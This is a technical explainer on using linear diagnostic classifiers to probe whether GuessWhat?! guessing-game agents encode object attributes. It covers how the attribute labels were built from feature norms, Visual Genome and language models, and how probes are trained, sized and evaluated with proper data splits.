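# Using Diagnostic Classifiers to Test Whether Grounded-Language Agents Encode Object Attributes

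## The agents, the guessing game and the idea of a probe

A grounded-language agent is a computer system that links words to what it sees or does. For example, it might ask questions about a photograph or turn a written instruction into the movements of a robot arm. Suppose an agent looks at a picture of a kitchen, asks a few questions and correctly picks out the microwave. It could do this without encoding that the object is metal, that it is white, or that people use it to heat food. To find out whether the agent encodes such facts, researchers train a diagnostic classifier, or probe, which is a small, separate classifier that predicts a property such as "white" from the numbers inside the agent.

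The word "grounded" comes from the symbol grounding problem, Stevan Harnad's 1990 question of how a symbol can get its meaning from anything other than more symbols. In *Visually Grounded Language Learning*, a review of the field, Suglia, Konstas and Lemon (2023) give the example of someone who first meets the word "pasticciotto" in a text. More text helps only to a point, while a picture of the pastry connects the word to something outside the text. They describe the concept behind the word as a composition of features, including how the thing looks, what it does and how it tastes. Testing an agent for object attributes means taking that description literally and checking the features one at a time.

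### Hidden states and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate calculations. Each stage produces a list of numbers, or vector, called a hidden state. In the agents discussed below, this vector contains hundreds of unlabelled numbers, so nobody can tell by looking at it whether it encodes an attribute such as "white".

Probing starts after the network is trained. The researcher keeps its weights (the numbers set during training) fixed, runs the network on many inputs and stores the hidden state for each one. These stored vectors are called frozen representations. The researcher pairs them with labels, such as white or not white, trains the probe on some of the pairs and tests it on the rest.

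A toy agent might have only three numbers in its hidden state. After a game about a white microwave, the state is (0.9, −0.2, 0.4), and after a game about a brown teddy bear it is (0.1, 0.8, 0.6). A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. If training has given the probe the weights 2, 0 and −1 and the constant −0.5, the microwave scores 1.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.9 and the bear scores 0.2 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.9. A score above zero counts as white. If the probe keeps classifying objects correctly in new games, the state contains information about whiteness that a weighted sum can recover.

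According to *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), the first studies of this kind date from 2015 and looked for grammatical and semantic properties in word vectors. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers to the successive layers of image-recognition networks. They compared their probes to thermometers and insisted that the measurement must not influence the model. If the probe's errors were used to adjust the network, training would write the property into the network and the probe would measure its own effect. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of the validation images, while a probe on the last block misclassified only 31%.

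That result is possible because each layer changes the form of the information, although no layer can add information about the picture that the pixels did not already contain. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside a printout of an image file's raw code. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger in time to run. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible a property is to a very simple classifier, which is narrower than testing whether the property is present at all.

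The term "diagnostic classifier" comes from work on language by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. Their network, which had a hidden state of 15 numbers, read sums spelled out in words and gave the answer. When it has just read "three" in "five minus ((two minus three) plus seven)", its state should contain −1, the value of the current bracket, if it solves each bracket separately, or 6 if it keeps a running total. To find out which method the network used, they trained linear probes to predict both sequences of intermediate values. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.95 with the running total and at 0.52 with the bracket values, and Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly keeps a running total.

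Their reasoning has carried over to almost every later use of the method. If a network computes or keeps track of some quantity, one should be able to extract that quantity from its hidden states, and if a probe fails to extract it, the network probably doesn't represent it. They chose a linear probe so that it would read out what was there without doing complicated calculations of its own. Later critics have questioned both inferences, but researchers now use the method on much larger models. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) applies linear probes to the hidden states of Qwen3-VL, a model that takes pictures and text. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that linear probes can recover an object's typical colour even when the picture is in greyscale.

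### The rules of GuessWhat?!

The agents studied here play a game that de Vries, Pietquin and colleagues introduced in *GuessWhat?!* (2016). Two players look at the same photograph. The Oracle is secretly assigned one object in it, and the Questioner has to identify that object by asking yes/no questions. The Oracle may answer "yes", "no" or "N/A", the last for questions that are ambiguous or impossible to answer from the picture, such as whether a person wears glasses when the face is out of view. The Questioner sees the list of candidate objects only when ready to guess, and a correct guess wins the game.

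One of the published games takes four questions. The Questioner first asks whether the object is a vase, and the Oracle says yes. The Questioner then asks whether it is partially visible and whether it is in the left corner, and the Oracle says no to both. Finally, the Questioner asks whether it is the turquoise and purple one, and the Oracle says yes, which makes the target clear.

De Vries and colleagues collected 155,280 such dialogues from paid online players, on 66,537 photographs of everyday scenes with between three and twenty objects each. The dialogues average 5.2 questions. People found the target about 95% of the time when the picture had three objects and about 70% of the time when it had twenty. The game suits a study of attributes because a player would need to know a good deal about objects to handle all the kinds of question people ask to narrow them down. Some questions are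 about position ("Is it on the bottom left of the picture?"), some about appearance ("Is it blue?"), some about kind ("Is it a vehicle?") and some about use ("Can you drive it?").

When machines play, the Questioner usually consists of two components, a question generator that writes the questions and a Guesser that picks the target at the end. A separate network plays the Oracle. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2025) still uses this three-part division of GuessWhat?!. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) gives large vision-language models a similar task, in which one model asks yes/no questions and its partner may answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear".

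### How the Guesser chooses

The Guesser needs two things: a vector for the dialogue and a vector for each candidate object. It then measures how well they match.

In the original design, an LSTM network reads the questions and answers word by word, updating its hidden state as it goes. Its last hidden state represents the whole conversation. Shekhar, Venkatesh and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond task success*, built an agent that also uses the image. It joins 1,024 numbers from the dialogue to 2,048 numbers from an image-recognition network and compresses them into 512, which they call the dialogue state. The question generator and the Guesser both use this vector, and training on both tasks shapes it. Below, "dialogue state" means this kind of vector after the last question and answer.

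The Guesser builds each candidate's vector from only two inputs. The first is a category embedding, a learned vector that stands for the kind of object. The game uses 80 categories, and all objects in a category share the same embedding. The second is a set of eight numbers for the object's bounding box, the rectangle that encloses it in the picture: the left, top, right and bottom edges, the two coordinates of the centre, the width and the height. The Guesser joins the two inputs and passes them through a small network. It uses the same network for every candidate, so it can handle any number of objects.

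Scoring is then a matter of one dot product per candidate: multiply the two vectors position by position and add up the results. With h for the dialogue state and rⱼ for the vector of candidate j, a function known as the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(oⱼ) = exp(h · rⱼ) / Σₖ exp(h · rₖ)

If three candidates score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities come out at about 67%, 24% and 9%, and the Guesser picks the first.

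Nothing in the candidate's vector describes its colour, material or shape. The people who annotated the photographs supplied the category label, so the Guesser does not have to recognise a vase. Suglia, Vergari and colleagues (2020), in *Imagining Grounded Conceptual Representations from Perceptual Information in Situated Guessing Games*, point out that a red apple and a green apple get the same category embedding. Only their boxes differ. Likewise, a Guesser that reads "the turquoise and purple one" has no candidate colours to compare that description with, and must tell one vase from another by position and size.

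### Why winning was not enough

This design already gives a reason to distrust the score. De Vries and colleagues tested several Guessers on gold dialogues (those written by human players). A random pick was wrong 82.9% of the time and a person 9.2%. Their LSTM Guesser was wrong 38.7% of the time without the photograph and 39.5% with image features added. They suspected that the features were too coarse, and that the questions and object annotations already carried most of the visual information. That may well be right, but it means that a Guesser can do fairly well at a visual game without access to the image. Much of its accuracy depends on the category labels. Suglia, Vergari and colleagues call the advantage from these labels "illusory" and cite an earlier finding that the Guesser's accuracy drops by 20% without them.

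Similar success rates can also hide different behaviour. Shekhar and colleagues compared their own agent with one that Strub and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning in *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems* (2017). With eight questions per game, Shekhar's agent found the target in 58.4% of games and Strub's in 56.3%, but the two agents produced very different language.

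GuessWhat?! shared this problem with the first large dataset of questions about pictures. According to a 2023 review by Suglia, Konstas and Lemon, a model could answer many of that dataset's questions from one source alone, such as the wording of the question, and so score well by using accidental regularities in the data. The concern also applies to current systems. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) presents a benchmark that measures how much they rely on expectations from text, and its guidelines require questions that models cannot answer through world knowledge or guesswork.

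In *CompGuessWhat?!* (2020), Alessandro Suglia and colleagues argued that a single score on the final task may not depend on whether an agent's hidden states have the properties one would want. They proposed keeping the game and adding two tests, one on unfamiliar situations and one on object attributes. For the attribute test, they trained a linear probe on the dialogue state.

After the last answer, the dialogue state should combine everything the conversation has established about the target and be enough to tell it from every other object in the scene. They hypothesized that a probe should therefore be able to predict the target's attributes from such a state with high accuracy. According to the *Attribute prediction task* page on the CompGuessWhat?! website, an agent that has played several games with a microwave as the target should have learned a representation of microwaves rich enough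 to set one apart from everything else in a picture.

In the 2020 paper's microwave game, the Questioner asks only whether the target is an appliance (yes), an oven (no) and a microwave (yes). The dialogue never mentions metal, white or heating food. If a probe can recover those attributes from the dialogue state, the agent must have picked them up from the photograph or from earlier games, so the hypothesis requires more than a memory of the conversation. Its weakness is that an agent can win without encoding the object's colour or material, because it only needs a dialogue state whose dot product with the microwave's vector is higher than with any other candidate's. Suglia and colleagues still expected attribute scores to correlate with gameplay accuracy, the share of games in which an agent picks the right object after a dialogue that the agents generated themselves. In their results,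 agents that played comparatively well had only moderate attribute scores.

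## Choosing the attributes and obtaining the labels

A probe learns from labelled examples. To test whether a dialogue state encodes "white" or "used to heat food", researchers must first list the attributes and decide which objects have each one. The label "has teeth" for a cat in a photograph could come from a person who looked at the photograph, a person who read only the word "cat", or a language model, and the three may not agree.

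People playing the game ask about an object's position, appearance, kind and use, which gives some idea of which attributes to include. In CompGuessWhat?!, Suglia and colleagues combined several existing resources to cover this range for thousands of photographs.

### The sources of the labels

The oldest of these resources is a set of feature norms that the psychologist Ken McRae and colleagues published in 2005. Feature norms are lists of the properties that people write down when they see a word. *Grounded Models of Semantic Representation* (Silberer and Lapata, 2012) describes how to turn such lists into numbers by dividing the number of participants who gave a property by the total for the word. In the paper's example, "dog" gets 0.60 for "has 4 legs" and 0.40 for "a pet", while "apple" gets 0.58 for "is crunchy" and 0.42 for "is round".

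The norms cover 541 words and 2,526 properties, but only 824 of the properties occur with two or more words. The other two thirds each belong to a single word and are of little use for probing, because testing for one of them in effect tests whether the agent has recognised that one kind of object.

Suglia and colleagues used Silberer and Lapata's extended version of the norms. Silberer, Ferrari and Lapata (2013) describe the extension in *Models of Semantic Representation with Visual Attributes*. They found photographs for 516 of the words, and two of them went through up to about a hundred pictures per word, marking every visual attribute that applied. This produced 412 attributes in eight classes, including 25 colours and patterns, 36 textures and materials and 125 parts. They also corrected mistakes in the norms. For example, eight of McRae's participants had wrongly thought that a catfish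 has scales.

Their list covered only visual attributes, not smell, sound or function, so it can supply "made of metal" and "has wheels" but not "used to heat food". For functional attributes, Suglia and colleagues used ImSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with an activity and the role each thing plays in it. The label for a picture of someone slicing bread identifies the person as the one slicing, the bread as the thing being sliced and the knife as the tool. These labels show what an object does, what can happen to it and what people use it for.

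Unlike the other two resources, Visual Genome describes particular objects, such as the microwave in a particular kitchen. It is a collection of photographs in which people drew boxes around objects and described each one, including its colour and size. The description of a whole picture, with its objects, their attributes and the relations between them, is called a scene graph.

### Attaching the labels to the objects in the game

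An object in GuessWhat?! has only a category label and a bounding box. The other resources have their own names and boxes, so Suglia and colleagues had to use rules to match them to the GuessWhat?! objects.

Suglia and colleagues first dropped every photograph without a scene graph, according to the project page, CompGuessWhat?!'s *GuessWhat?! game*. This left 65,700 dialogues. The copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, divides them into 46,341 for training, 9,738 for validation and 9,621 for testing. Suglia and colleagues give the total as 40.79% of the original dataset, but it is 42.3% of the 155,280 dialogues that de Vries and colleagues reported. Suglia and colleagues presumably counted from a slightly different version.

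Suglia and colleagues then matched the category names using WordNet, a dictionary database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific. Two entries get a similarity score based on how close they are in the hierarchy, and the threshold for accepting a match was 0.75. A threshold below 1 allows a category to be given labels from a closely related one when the exact word is missing, but some of those labels may be true only of the related category.

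To match individual objects, they compared boxes and required an overlap above 0.5. Overlap is usually measured as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if two boxes are 100 by 100 pixels and one is shifted 20 pixels to the right, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000 in total. The overlap is 0.67, so the objects count as the same. With a shift of 40 pixels, the boxes share 6,000 pixels and cover 14,000, so the overlap is 0.43 and the match fails.

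When no box in the scene graph matches the object, its colour and size can't be copied from a description. Its labels can then come only from its category and its own box. The category is enough for a label such as "used to heat food", and the box gives a rough position in the picture, but neither gives a colour such as "white".

Finally, Suglia and colleagues removed rare attributes, since a classifier can learn little from a handful of positive examples, leaving 1,997 abstract and 4,085 situated attributes. Their published code, CompGuessWhat's *Probing classifiers for Attribute prediction task*, stores one table of abstract attributes and one of situated attributes for each photograph. Each table has a row for every object and a column for every attribute. Anyone who wants to repeat the study needs these tables, because the copy on Hugging Face contains the questions, answers, categories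 and boxes but no attribute labels.

Hugging Face lists the dataset's annotations as "machine-generated". People wrote most of the underlying descriptions, but rules matched the descriptions to objects in the game. A label can therefore be wrong because of a bad match as well as an annotator's mistake.

### Abstract, situated and location attributes

An abstract attribute is one that the dataset assigns to a whole category, such as "used to heat food" for microwaves. A situated attribute belongs to one object in one image, such as "red" for a particular apple. The project page uses the terms "intentional" and "extensional" for what seems to be the same distinction. There are also location attributes, which record whether the object is at the top, bottom, left, right or centre of the image.

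Suppose a photograph shows a white microwave on the left and a black one on the right. They have identical rows in the abstract table, since both are appliances that heat food, but their rows in the situated table differ, as do their locations.

Abstract attributes follow almost entirely from the category, though there may be exceptions where names were matched loosely. If they followed completely, a table with one row for each of the game's 80 categories would give the right answer for all 1,997 abstract attributes of every object in the dataset. An agent whose dialogue state contains only "microwave" could then get a perfect score on them, provided that the probe learned the table. The large number of attributes makes the test look more demanding than it is. Situated attributes are not determined by the category. Knowing that the target is a microwave helps a probe guess "white", because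 many microwaves are white, but does not let it distinguish a white microwave from a black one.

Colour, material and typical use fall at different points in this scheme:

| Property | Example | Kind of attribute | Source of the label | Can two microwaves differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use | used to heat food | abstract | ImSitu | no |
| Material | made of metal | abstract or situated | norms or Visual Genome | only if situated |
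| Colour | white | situated | Visual Genome | yes |
| Location | left | location | bounding box | yes |

Typical use is the clearest example of an attribute whose label stays the same across photographs of an object. A microwave is labeled as a thing for heating food, even if a photograph shows someone using it as a cupboard.

Colour can be a fact about a category as well as about an individual object, because people know the typical colours of things. The norms list "is purple" for the eggplant, for example. But category-level labels become odd for objects that come in many colours. Silberer and colleagues labelled concepts rather than individual images, and their entry for "bike" includes "is black", "is red", "is grey" and "is silver". To train a classifier for an attribute, they used all the training pictures of every concept with that attribute as positive examples, so a photograph of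 a red bicycle served as an example of "is silver". That was reasonable for describing the meaning of the word "bike", but it would be useless for finding out whether an agent knows which bicycle the dialogue was about.

An object's category determines its material in some cases but not others. Nearly all bicycles are made of metal, while a chair may be wooden or plastic. Silberer and colleagues give the concept "bike" the attribute "made of metal", whereas an annotator describing a scene can label one chair wooden and another plastic. Researchers who probe for material need to say whether their labels apply to concepts or to individual objects, because a high score on concept labels may only mean that the agent recognised the object.

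Researchers should choose attributes based on the claim they want to test. To test whether an agent learns general knowledge about microwaves by playing, they should use abstract attributes, but they must rule out the object's category as an explanation for the classifier's success. To test whether the agent keeps track of what it sees, they must use attributes that vary between objects of the same category.

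### Attributes that nobody listed

When people list the properties of a thing, they write down what strikes them and leave out most of what they know. Oneata, Elliott and Frank (2025), in *Seeing What Tastes Good*, a study of the object attributes that image and language models encode, observe that "has teeth" appears in McRae's norms for the tiger but not for the cat. The participants would all have agreed that cats have teeth, but teeth come to mind more readily with tigers. Silberer and colleagues noticed that the norms also list pulp for the orange but not for the lemon, and omit lights and a bumper for the car.

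*AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "has a long neck". Most people mention this property when asked to list the properties of giraffes and swans, but for little else. Yet most agree, if asked directly, that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello also have long necks. Norms usually come from listing alone, so they can omit properties that people would confirm if asked.

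A table of labels records a zero both for a property that the object lacks and for one that nobody mentioned. If nobody mentioned that cats have teeth, every cat in the training data becomes an example of something without teeth. During testing, a correct prediction that a cat has teeth counts as a false positive, so the probe's F1 score falls because of an error in the labels rather than in the agent.

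McRae's norms omit many visual attributes. When Silberer and colleagues went through their photographs, they found an average of 19 attributes per concept. About 14.5 of these, or three quarters, were missing from the norms for that concept, although they appeared there for other concepts. Adding the missing labels was careful but slow work. One of them labelled each concept, another reviewed the labels, and they worked through one category at a time (food, then animals, then vehicles) to keep the labels consistent. If an attribute was true but the pictures didn't show it, such as the pit inside a plum, they kept it and marked it as lacking evidence. That mark is useful for probing because it identifies attributes that an agent shouldn't be expected to detect from the photographs.

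### Completing the norms with language models

More recent studies leave this work to language models. Oneata and colleagues took McRae's attributes, dropped those that occurred with fewer than five concepts, and merged near-duplicates such as "used by the military", "used by soldiers" and "used by the army". This left 278 attributes. Their objects were the 1,854 concepts of THINGS, a collection of object photographs. They then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether each attribute was a common trait of each concept. Each question included a short definition so that the model would not confuse two senses of a word. The labeling took more than 515,000 questions and cost $127.64.

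The number of concepts with the attribute "tastes good" rose from 28 to 335, "is dangerous" from 121 to 299 and "lays eggs" from 39 to 83. Some of the increase comes from the new list of concepts being more than three times as long, rather than from filling gaps. If the earlier counts refer to McRae's 541 words, the share of concepts that taste good rose from about 5% to 18%, while the share that lay eggs fell from about 7% to 4%. The raw counts therefore don't measure how many missing labels the model supplied.

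As a check, Oneata and colleagues picked ten attributes, one of each type, and looked at the pairs that McRae's participants had supplied. GPT-4o confirmed between 94% and 100% of them. This is good evidence that the model rarely rejects what people consider true, but it doesn't show how often the model adds a false attribute, since a model that answered "yes" to every question would confirm 100%. Measuring that error also requires pairs that people have judged to be false.

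Suresh and colleagues had people list properties for 786 concepts and kept about 8,200 of the properties. They then asked 556 other participants to judge 10,545 concept-property pairs, with at least five judgments for each pair. The participants disagreed on about 40% of the pairs, so the researchers tested language models only on the 6,122 on which everyone gave the same answer.

Their measure, d′, rewards a model for accepting true pairs and penalises it for accepting false ones:

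d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of true pairs that the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false pairs that it accepts. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that accepts 93.3% of the true pairs and 6.7% of the false ones has a d′ of 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. Flan-T5 XXL, an open model from Google, tended to answer "true" too often, so Suresh and colleagues passed the pairs it accepted to GPT-4o and kept only those that GPT-4o also accepted. This raised d′ above 3.

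With this procedure they filled in a table of about 6.4 million combinations. The average number of properties per concept rose from about 20 to about 700, and the share of properties that belonged to only one concept fell from 78% to 5%. The second change may matter more for probing, because a probe can't learn to distinguish a property from an object's name unless several kinds of object have that property.

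The table is also large, and most of its combinations are false, so a false-alarm rate of only 1% would add some 60,000 wrong labels. Suresh and colleagues accept that false positives may account for some of the increase. As an independent check, they had 31 students choose which of two words was more similar to a target word, in 1,424 trials where the original and the completed norms predicted different answers. The majority of the students agreed with the completed norms 86.2% of the time, for example by putting the accordion closer to the flute than to the geyser. The added labels must therefore be largely sensible. But a few bad properties hardly affect similarity, which depends on hundreds of them at once, whereas a probe for "is dangerous" depends on the labels in that one column.

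Object-attribute pairs on which people disagree may have no correct label. Oneata and colleagues give two arguable cases, whether a corkscrew is dangerous and whether tomato sauce is sweet. When they asked GPT-4o for true or false, the reply was occasionally "sometimes", and they wrote a program that converted every reply into one or the other. In the finished table, the converted labels look as definite as "has wheels" for a car. It would be safer to keep the contested pairs separate and report a probe's score with and without them.

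The wording of the question also affects the labels. Oneata and colleagues asked for common traits. Suresh and colleagues told their human judges to accept anything that is sometimes true, and gave "brown" for "dog" as an example. Under that instruction, a dog would be labelled brown, and presumably black and white as well. As with the silver bicycle, a label given to the concept may be wrong for a particular object, and a larger table repeats the problem across more concepts. Attributes that vary between objects of the same kind should be left out of any list that a language model fills in from concept names.

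This also limits what the method can repair in CompGuessWhat?!. A language model could easily fill in the missing abstract attributes for the 80 categories. The situated labels also have gaps, because an annotator who calls a microwave white may not mention that it is shiny, and an object without a matching box has no description. A person, or a model that takes images, has to look at the photograph to fill those gaps, because they can't be filled from the word "microwave" alone.

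## Extracting the hidden states and training the probe

Once every object has its attribute labels, the researcher runs the agent on a set of games, stores one vector per game and fits a probe that maps the vectors to the labels. According to Belinkov, the probe's score depends on the agent, the agent's training data, the probe itself and the data used for probing. The effect of a careless choice in any of these can be mistaken for a property of the agent.

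### Which vector to read

A Questioner has several vectors that one could probe. In Shekhar and colleagues' agent, GDSE (grounded dialogue state encoder), these include the text encoder's 1,024-number output and the 512-number dialogue state. Suglia and colleagues probed both for *CompGuessWhat?!*. Probing the text encoder's output shows how much information the words of the dialogue carry, while probing the dialogue state shows what remains after the picture is added and the combined information is compressed to half as many numbers.

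Newer models can be probed in many more places. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) applies linear probes throughout a model that takes images and text, rather than to one component. Such models also keep a separate vector for each small patch of the image, so the researcher has to decide which patches belong to the object. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (de Senneville, Bou and colleagues, 2026) averages the vectors of all the patches that the object covers. The guessing-game agents don't need this step because they have a single vector per turn, but that vector has to represent the whole conversation and scene.

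Suglia and colleagues read the hidden state after the last turn. It is easy to be off by one here, because Shekhar and colleagues compute hₜ from the question-answer pairs up to t − 1, and the agent then uses it to write question t. After a game of five questions, the right vector is therefore h₆. Storing h₅ omits the last answer, which in human games is often a "yes" that confirms the target.

Reading the state at every turn takes little extra work and shows when an attribute becomes available. In the microwave game, only the final answer establishes the category. If a probe can recover "used to heat food" only after that answer, the attribute probably became available with the category. If it can recover "white" before the first question, it is picking up something about the photograph, since nobody has told the agent which object is the target yet. This would suit agents such as the one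 in *Guessing State Tracking for Visual Dialogue* (2020), which updates its guess during the dialogue, whereas earlier Guessers decided once at the end. However, states from the same game closely resemble each other. At 5.2 questions per game, there would be about five times as many vectors but no new target objects.

The input must also have exactly the form that the network expects. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a probe on the language model Mistral-7B that performed at chance because the software had inserted the start-of-text marker twice. Removing the duplicate changed the result. A researcher who missed the fault might have concluded that the model did not encode the property.

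### The agents before and after fine-tuning

Suglia and colleagues compared two designs, each before and after a second round of training. In the original model by de Vries and colleagues, the question generator and the Guesser are separate networks, while in GDSE they share the dialogue state. Each hidden state has 512 numbers, except those from GDSE's text encoder, which have 1,024.

Both designs start with supervised learning. The question generator learns to reproduce human questions, and the Guesser learns to pick the target from human dialogues. The original model then goes through the reinforcement learning described in *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems*, which updates only the question generator and keeps the Guesser and the Oracle fixed. The question generator plays whole games and receives a reward of 1 if the Guesser picks the right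 object and 0 otherwise. Given the same human dialogue, the Guesser's state is identical before and after reinforcement learning, so a probe can detect a difference between the two versions only if it uses the question generator's state.

In GDSE's second round, called cooperative learning, the agent plays new games about randomly chosen objects in the training photographs, and its guessing errors are used to update the Guesser and the shared encoder. Every fifth pass over the data retrains the question generator on human dialogues so that it adapts to the altered encoder. With eight questions per game, this raised accuracy from 49.7% to 58.4%. Because cooperative learning changes the dialogue state itself, a probe can test whether better play came with better encoding of attributes. Neither kind of fine-tuning gives the agent any attribute labels.

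### Whose dialogues, and which games

The probe needs a dialogue for each target, written by either people or the agents. Suglia and colleagues used the human ("gold") dialogues and kept only the successful ones. This left 38,901 games for training, 8,159 for validation and 8,090 for testing, which together make up about 84% of the dataset.

With gold dialogues, every agent reads the same words about the same object, so differences in score come from the agents' states and not from the quality of their questions. Generated questions are often poor. In one published example, the supervised question generator asks "Is it a ball?" four times in a row and gets "no" each time. The Oracle network also answers 21.5% of questions incorrectly. De Vries and colleagues found that their Guesser's error rate rose from 38.7% on human dialogues to 53.2% on generated ones, even in the better of two versions.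 A probe on states from generated dialogues would therefore often have to predict the attributes of an object that the dialogue had failed to identify.

The agent never reads human (gold) dialogues when it plays. The mismatch is largest for the agent trained by reinforcement learning, whose questions average 4.0 words or symbols, compared with 7.1 for the supervised version with its usual search method. It also used only 1,194 different words on the test games, compared with 2,893 for the supervised version. Its state after a long human question may be unlike any state it reaches in its own games. Gold dialogues are the right choice for comparing what agents can extract from good information, but gameplay accuracy comes from generated dialogues, so probe and gameplay accuracy describe the agent under different conditions. Probing the same agent on both kinds of dialogue would show how much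 this matters.

Keeping only successful games removes cases in which the human players misunderstood each other. It also makes the test easier, because people lose more often when the target is small or the scene is crowded.

Suglia and colleagues also cut long dialogues to the last ten turns. This removes more information about abstract attributes than about colour or position, because people ask about broad kinds, such as furniture, almost only at the beginning. However, few games are longer than ten turns, and the missing turns are the least informative, since long dialogues tend to begin with a run of "no" answers.

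When a model produced no state for a game, they substituted a vector of zeros. A probe can learn nothing from these vectors except how common each attribute is, and in the test set they make the agent look worse for what may be a technical reason. It would be cleaner to drop those games for all the agents and report how many there were.

### The probe and its loss function

For each type of attribute the probe is a single linear layer followed by a sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a probability:

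p = sigmoid(Wd + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here d is the dialogue state, W is a table of weights with one row per attribute, and b holds one constant per attribute. The output p contains one probability per attribute. These need not add up to 1, because a microwave can be white, shiny and metal at once. In the toy example of the white microwave, the linear score of 0.9 becomes a probability of 0.71.

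Training adjusts W and b to minimise the binary cross-entropy, summed over the attributes a:

L = −Σₐ [yₐ log pₐ + (1 − yₐ) log(1 − pₐ)]

The label yₐ is 1 if the object has the attribute and 0 if not. The probability of 0.71 that the microwave is white adds 0.34 to the loss if the label is 1 and 1.24 if it is 0. Suglia and colleagues minimised this loss with Adam, a standard method that adjusts each weight's step size during training. They used early stopping, ending the training when the F1 score on the validation games no longer improved. For this score, they counted an attribute as predicted when its probability exceeded 0.75.

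A single linear probe with 1,997 outputs differs little from 1,997 separate linear probes. The loss changes the weights of attribute a in proportion to (pₐ − yₐ)d, which doesn't depend on any other attribute. The outputs are connected only through shared settings, most importantly when training stops. A common attribute such as "made of metal" and a rare one may need very different amounts of training, but the joint probe stops both at the same point. Separate probes avoid this and let researchers choose the examples for each attribute. De Senneville and colleagues train one probe for each of 570 attributes, using 16 positive and 16 negative examples. Their probes average 69.6% accuracy, while the vision-language model itself gets 83.0% when asked about the same attributes. With so few examples, part of that gap could come from the probes.

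Class weighting, an option when attributes are rare, makes errors on positive examples count for more. Suglia and colleagues did not use it. Suppose an attribute is true of one game in a hundred. A probe that finds no useful information in the state will then settle on a probability of 0.01 for every object. To reach 0.75, the odds have to rise from 1:99 to 3:1, so the evidence in the state must multiply them by 297. If positive examples counted 99 times as much, the probe would start from 0.5 and the evidence would only have to triple the odds. With weighting, the probe therefore detects more of the rare attributes, but it also produces more false alarms, and its outputs no longer correspond to real frequencies.

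Choosing equal numbers of positive and negative examples has much the same effect. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses 5,000 of each for every concept. That is impossible for most attributes in the guessing game, and a balanced test set would hide how often a probe gives false positives on ordinary objects.

### How many weights for how many games

For a state of 512 numbers and 1,997 abstract attributes, W contains 512 × 1,997 = 1,022,464 weights, or about 26 for each of the 38,901 training games. The situated attributes require 2.09 million weights, and using the text encoder instead of the dialogue state doubles both weight counts.

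Because the rows of W are almost independent, it is fairer to compare parameters with games for one attribute than to use these totals. Each attribute has 512 weights and a constant to fit on 38,901 games, or about 76 games per parameter. That is enough for a common attribute. But if an attribute appears in only 50 of the games, the probe has only 50 positive examples for its 513 parameters and can easily find a combination that fits those examples by accident.

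Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, tried to calculate how much data a comparison between two probes needs. They recommend running a small pilot study, taking half the difference between the two scores as the permitted error ε, and solving a formula from learning theory for the number of examples:

n = 2 log(2|F| / δ) / ε²

|F| is the number of different probes that are possible, and δ is the accepted risk of a larger error, which they set at one in a hundred million. For two agents that differ by ten percentage points in accuracy, ε is 0.05, and their way of counting gives about 38,000 examples for a state of 512 numbers. That is almost exactly what the guessing game supplies.

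The count is wrong because Zhu and colleagues multiply the number of weights by the 2³² possible values of each weight. In fact, 513 weights with 2³² values each allow (2³²)⁵¹³ combinations, and with that figure the formula gives a requirement of about nine million games, too many for the theory to provide a useful limit. Their experiments are better support for the recommended sizes. In their case studies, these sizes gave at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two probes. For a new agent, it is simpler to train the probe on a quarter, a half and all of the games. If the test score is still rising at the end, the probe needs more data, and a low score is weak evidence about the agent.

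### Splitting the data

A test is fair only if the probe cannot succeed by memorising its training examples. In GuessWhat?!, each photograph appears in 2.3 games on average, and some of these games share a target. Suppose 70% of all games are randomly assigned to the training set. If a photograph has three games and one is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is 1 − 0.3² = 91%. GDSE receives identical image features for all three games, so a probe could identify the photograph and repeat the attributes it learned in training.

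| Split by | What it keeps apart | What can still be on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Game | identical dialogues | other games about the same object |
| Object | games with the same target | other objects in the same photograph |
| Image | all games on one photograph | other objects of the same category |
| Category | all objects of one kind | the same photograph, unless images are split too |

De Vries and colleagues assigned 70% of the images to training, 15% to validation and 15% to testing, keeping all the dialogues about an image in the same set. Shekhar and colleagues trained GDSE on this split. A replication should also use it for the probe, because a new random split would put images the agent was trained on into the probe's test set.

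Studies of language models suggest how much leakage can affect a probe's score. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tests probes that detect false answers, using a dataset with several questions about each scientist. It reports AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On Llama, a small non-linear probe scored 0.904 when the questions were split at random and 0.765 when all the questions about each scientist were kept together. Some of the drop may come from another difference between the two procedures, and a second method fell only from 0.917 to 0.908. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), grouping the variants of each problem changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003 in any of five models. Leakage may therefore not inflate a score, but the only way to find out is to run the grouped split.

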